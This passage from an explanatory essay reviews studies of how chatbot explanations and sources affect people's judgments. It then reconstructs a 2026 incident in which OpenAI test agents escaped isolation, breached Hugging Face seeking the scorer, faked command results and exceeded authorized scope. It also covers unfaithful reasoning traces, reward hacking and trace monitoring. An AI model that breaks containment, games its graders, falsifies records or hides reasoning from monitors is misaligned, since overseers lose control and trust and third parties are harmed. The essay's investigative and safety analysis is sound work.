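Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Only the sources made people agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

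Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people would have asked one 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it gave an explanation. A follow-up question might have exposed the mistake, so the explanation could do harm outside the experiment even if it hardly changed people's first judgment.

#### An answer that contradicts itself

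Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and 83.3 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. A visibly contradictory explanation can also make people less likely to believe a wrong answer than no explanation would, since they agreed less with the contradictory answers than with unexplained wrong answers.

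But nearly 70 percent still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, even though the texts were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. The researchers did not add or remove the contradictions, which happened to occur in three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

A chatbot could help by pointing out a contradiction so that the reader doesn't have to find it. Comparing several attempts at a maths problem does this by showing a disagreement that a single answer would have hidden.

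#### Links that people don't open

The benefit of the sources is surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20 percent for those who had none. Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

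The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite other research that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in AI search engines. If a source doesn't support an answer and the reader doesn't open it, the source can only mislead her. A link makes an answer easier to check, but it also makes the answer look already checked. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, doctors were far more likely to switch to a wrong answer when it came with a citation.

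### Evidence on the same page

People may open more sources if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this claim false, with 31 percent certainty.

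Participants could open two documents for each claim by clicking beside the verdict. In the windmill case, one document showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The full quotation also said that a turbine on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Everyone had access to the evidence, but the explanations differed. One group saw reasons for the verdict. A second saw reasons for how certain the AI was, such as a conflict between the two documents. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

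| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |
| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference. Overall, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents, but their decisions were no worse, so perhaps the explanations served as adequate summaries. Some participants also compared the explanations with the documents and noticed when the AI had misread one.

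The experiment can't establish whether the evidence made people discerning, because no group went without it. Participants may also have opened documents so often partly because they had little else to do and the instructions told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot a question on the way to work is in a different position.

The difference between right and wrong verdicts isn't directly comparable with discernment in the other experiments either, because choosing "do more research" is much easier than declaring the AI wrong. People chose it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts, which would mean a lot of extra work for a fact-checking organization.

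A pilot of the study shows how strongly people can prefer evidence. The researchers asked a few people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. These people often read the documents and ignored the AI altogether, so the researchers had to change the question and limit the time to five minutes per claim.

Participants also wanted to know where the documents came from, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Without that information, some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Statistics are a poor sign of this, because anyone can put a number in a false claim. A system that shows evidence should also show who published it.

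### From a percentage to the calculation behind it

The evidence for some answers is a calculation on the user's own data. Suppose an online shop's manager asks a chatbot where customers from South Africa on mobile phones give up. The chatbot reports that 31.3 percent abandon their purchase between putting an item in the cart and checking out. The manager might assume that 31.3 percent of people with something in their cart leave without buying it.

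*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot's correct figure would have misled a manager. Of all visitors, 67.3 percent put something in the cart and 36.0 percent reached the checkout. The chatbot subtracted one from the other and got 31.3 percent, which is a share of all visitors. Among people who had something in their cart, the share who left was 31.3 / 67.3, or about 47 percent, so the manager would have underestimated the problem.

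Law and colleagues built a chatbot that records each step of its analysis and links every figure to the steps that produced it. When the manager points at "31.3%", a panel shows which visitors the chatbot selected, what share of them reached each stage and how it calculated the difference. Existing chatbots often show program code instead, which many managers can't read.

The researchers tested the links by asking 90 people whose work involved data analysis to rate ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The researchers had put mistakes in four of them. For example, one claim gave the share of visits by people aged 45 to 70 that came from email, but its calculation covered all ages.

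| Average rating | No explanation | Program code and its output | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Difference | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |

The linked steps produced by far the largest difference, but the comparison was unfair because only that group had a system that marked wrong claims in red and marked the conflicting figure in the panel. People may have believed the red marking without looking at the steps. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to a real checking system, which would miss some mistakes and mark some correct claims as wrong.

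The group with program code gives cleaner evidence, because nothing in the code was marked. Without an explanation, people rated wrong claims slightly higher than right ones. With the code and its output, they rated wrong claims more than two points lower, although 16 of the 30 people in this group were beginners or had never programmed. They may have compared the claim with the printed output, since they didn't need to understand the program to see that 1,844 is not "over 2,000".

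In an earlier experiment with another 90 people, all ten claims were right. Code and linked steps each raised the accuracy ratings from about 0.9 to about 2.5. Because no claim was wrong, this result alone couldn't show whether the explanations helped people judge accuracy or merely persuaded them, so the second experiment was needed to test how people responded to mistakes. Both experiments measured only how accurate people thought the claims were. Law and colleagues acknowledge that someone might recognize a wrong figure and still not know how to correct it.

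### Explanations that differ when the answer is wrong

An explanation can help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different to her when the answer is wrong. If a model can produce equally good arguments for either answer, its argument gives her no reason to change her mind, however clear or polite it is.

None of Theta's 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, but three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers did. A reader who found a contradiction should have rejected the answer. Finding none was only weak support for an answer, because 9 of the remaining 21 answers were still wrong, or 43 percent, compared with 50 percent before she checked. If she rejected every contradictory answer and accepted the rest, her discernment would be 25 points.

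New evidence is more useful because it doesn't depend on the model making a mistake in its explanation. A document about wind turbines has the same content whether the model's verdict is right or wrong, so it will conflict with a wrong verdict. This advantage shrinks if the model chooses the documents, because it could find a page that supports almost any claim. Kim and colleagues checked that their sources were relevant and mostly accurate, and Warren and colleagues took theirs from an existing collection. Neither study shows how well people do with evidence a model picked to support its own mistake.

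Explanations that argue both sides require more of the reader. They always include a case against the answer, so the presence of objections doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. Readers have to tell strong objections to a wrong answer from weak objections to a right one. For the exam problems, people's ability to do this seems to have depended on what they already knew. The table shows the share of correct judgments by how well people thought they could solve each problem.

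| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, and some of them may have abandoned a correct judgment after reading the two-sided one. The two-sided explanation was most useful to people who might have solved the problem with more time, perhaps because they knew enough to weigh the arguments. People who couldn't solve it did about equally well with the two-sided explanation, the summary or the full trace, and not much better than guessing with any of them. Some of these percentages come from very few judgments, so the pattern needs confirming, but it fits the finding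 that the students judged maths answers slightly less well with a justification.

It also fits the idea that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier, since the difficulty of checking depends on the reader as well as the text. A person who knows the answer has nothing left to check. Someone with some of the necessary knowledge may need only a pointer to the doubtful step, while a person with none can't check that step even after finding it. A document she can understand or a qualified second opinion would help her more than a longer argument from the same model.

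These aids don't have to accurately reflect how the model reached its verdict. Even a source the model never used can show that the verdict is wrong. But it can't show why a model acted as it did, which investigators wanted to know after AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

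## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents, explained afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can run commands and work on a task over many steps. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

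People asked for an explanation of the break-in only after the damage was done. They needed it to establish what had happened, why, and who should be held responsible, whereas a loan officer or a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether to accept an AI system's output.

### Who needed to know what

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own research systems. On July 20, the two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21.

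| | Main questions | Where to look for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Who got in, what did they reach, and are they out? | Both companies' system logs |
| Its users | Did anyone read or change my data? | Hugging Face's logs |
| Regulators and courts | What did OpenAI know beforehand, and who decided to continue? | Alerts, staff messages and decisions |
| The public and other AI developers | Why did the agents do it, and could it happen again? | Reasoning traces, training records and repeated tests |

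Hugging Face could answer many of its own questions without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Most users probably needed to know only what the investigators reported: the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and had not affected other customers' models or data.

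Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said the company could not use closed language models to analyze the attack because of their safety restrictions, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company had to switch to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own computers.

### How investigators reconstructed the events

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published their own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

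They had two main sources. The first was a message board that the agents had improvised without permission, which held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and its reasoning trace. They could check what an agent told the others against the transcript of what it did.

To find out whether any important transcripts were missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that posted each of 93 messages and the likely source of six more. They therefore think their transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

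The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated it from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When they tested this method on times they already knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

The completeness of the transcripts mattered a great deal. OpenAI first provided about 285, which turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the agents' activity. The researchers learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts only after OpenAI provided a much larger set on the third visit. They would have missed the falsification if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

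The records establish the main events fairly firmly. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, though the second figure is approximate because an AI model sorted the transcripts. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was available to the public. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The two companies' records match, which leaves little doubt about whose agents were responsible.

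### What the agents were trying to achieve

It is harder to say why the agents did it. Wijk and colleagues' preliminary conclusion is that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether an agent had passed its exercise. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

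By their account, many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. The agents soon found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they wrote in their traces that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had used a shortcut. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about how it worked in Hugging Face's systems.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the researchers could tell, it didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Someone who saw only their actions would struggle to understand why agents with the right answers went on to attack another company. The traces show that they were acting on a false assumption about the scorer.

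OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises. Hugging Face's investigators also thought so, and one of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

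| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore expressed both of the disputed motives. The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. But the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent that wanted records of earlier attempts might have been looking for either a solution or clues about the scoring.

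Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way, but the difference matters to people who design tests. Moving the solutions somewhere safer might remove the temptation to break out if agents want the solutions, but agents that want to fool the scorer will still have the same reason to do it.

#### Evidence that doesn't depend on the traces

Both accounts agree that impossible exercises played a large part, and some of the evidence doesn't rely on what agents wrote about their motives. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may still have been possible, but the agents that looked for help were clearly the ones that were stuck.

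OpenAI also ran new tests to see what would have changed the agents' behavior. In preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the exercises. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation. It identifies something OpenAI could have done differently, but not what any agent intended.

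A stated motive also doesn't explain how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI searched its training records and found cases in which a model got around a restriction and was rewarded for completing the task. This behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. A model trained like this may look for a way around any obstacle, whatever reason it gives at the time.

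That part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with the outside researchers excluded how the behavior arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to examine this too, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, the investigators would train a comparable model without the misplaced rewards and see whether it behaved better. Without such a test, the rise during training is good evidence of a cause but not proof.

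### Why a trace is uncertain evidence of motive

An agent's trace may leave out what led to its action. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a cause themselves, so that they know in advance what it is.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models questions that included a hint toward a wrong answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them. Instead, it supported the wrong answer as if the models had reached it without the hint.

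Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still left out a lot. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Another part of the same study is closer to what happened at OpenAI. The researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

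These results make it risky to count motives in traces. If agents mentioned a wish to help other agents in only a quarter of the cases where it influenced them, it would have influenced about 84 agents, though only 21 expressed it. The true rate is unknown, so the table can't show how common each motive was.

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. That is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of written signs is especially weak evidence, because agents could have avoided human attention without writing about it. The researchers say they can't rule out stronger examples.

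A trace is better evidence of what an agent had taken into account. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. These notes make it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood the limits of the exercise.

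Nobody could measure how faithful the main model's traces were. OpenAI deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident, so the outside researchers could not question it. They had only the transcripts, whereas an aviation investigator can in principle repeat a collision-avoidance system's calculation.

#### Altered records and AI analysts

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, agents had faked the result of a command. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful forgery would have been harder to detect.

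The agents wanted to deceive the scorer but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, so the trace sometimes showed that the record of an action was false. In one case, an agent ran a test command, got a fake result, and wrote in its trace that the forgery had worked.

The researchers also couldn't read everything themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

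They did catch the AI analyst being too charitable to an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. So an explanation can be wrong if the trace misrepresents the cause of an action or if the summary misrepresents the trace.

Readers of the published report see less of the evidence than the researchers did. OpenAI allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages from the traces word for word, so they had to paraphrase the others. Readers can check how well the conclusions fit the published passages, but not whether those passages are typical.

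### What traces are still useful for

The experiments with hints may exaggerate the problem for long, complicated actions. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it can hardly plan an attack over several days that way. In 2025, researchers at METR tested this idea with hints too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing, and the traces almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

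Traces can also help people catch misconduct. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the trace, but 60 percent when it could see only the actions.

The same study showed how a company could lose this advantage. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A company that rewards innocent-looking traces may therefore end up with traces that reveal less cheating. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their traces, and suggest that this may be one reason the agents were so open.

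OpenAI says its current system for monitoring traces would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for and doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Staff who get dozens of false alarms a day might well start to dismiss them, as pilots might with needless collision alerts.

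A trace doesn't have to be as reliable for monitoring as it does for investigating motive. It only has to point staff to something suspicious, and they can then check the agent's commands. The alert is still useful if the stated reason is wrong but the agent really was breaking into another company's servers.

### Warnings that needed no explanation

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI already had several warnings that didn't depend on reading traces. OpenAI says that in late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. It says that on June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

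On July 5, after a system failure, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

Staff knew on June 27 that agents were doing something they shouldn't, which was reason enough to pause the test, though a clearer account of the agents' motives might have made the danger more obvious. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

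In Bovens's sense, OpenAI is accountable for this, not the agents, since it chose the exercises, switched off safeguards and restarted the tests.

The outside researchers could question it about only part of this. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove any information that wasn't already public. The agreement also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting to keep good relations with AI companies affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

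A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. Such an investigator could have examined the decision to restart the tests as well as the agents' behavior.

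### What official inquiries have established

Official inquiries have so far produced more questions and allegations than findings. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company had inadequate safeguards, created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants a court order and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. No court has tested these claims.

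Part of the suit concerns what OpenAI disclosed. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. They weren't necessarily successful attacks, but if the figures are right, the public had no chance to ask about most of them.

The complaint also mentions alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. An organization in that position first needs prompt notice that an agent was in its systems, a list of what the agent accessed, and the name of someone at OpenAI who will deal with the consequences. A detailed study of the agent's reasoning months later would be a poor substitute. People whose records were on such a site would need the same facts to protect themselves.

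On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

To judge these allegations, a court will mostly need OpenAI's alerts, staff messages and records of who decided what. A trace from July 11 might help the court understand why an agent attacked Hugging Face, but the trace can't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests on June 27.
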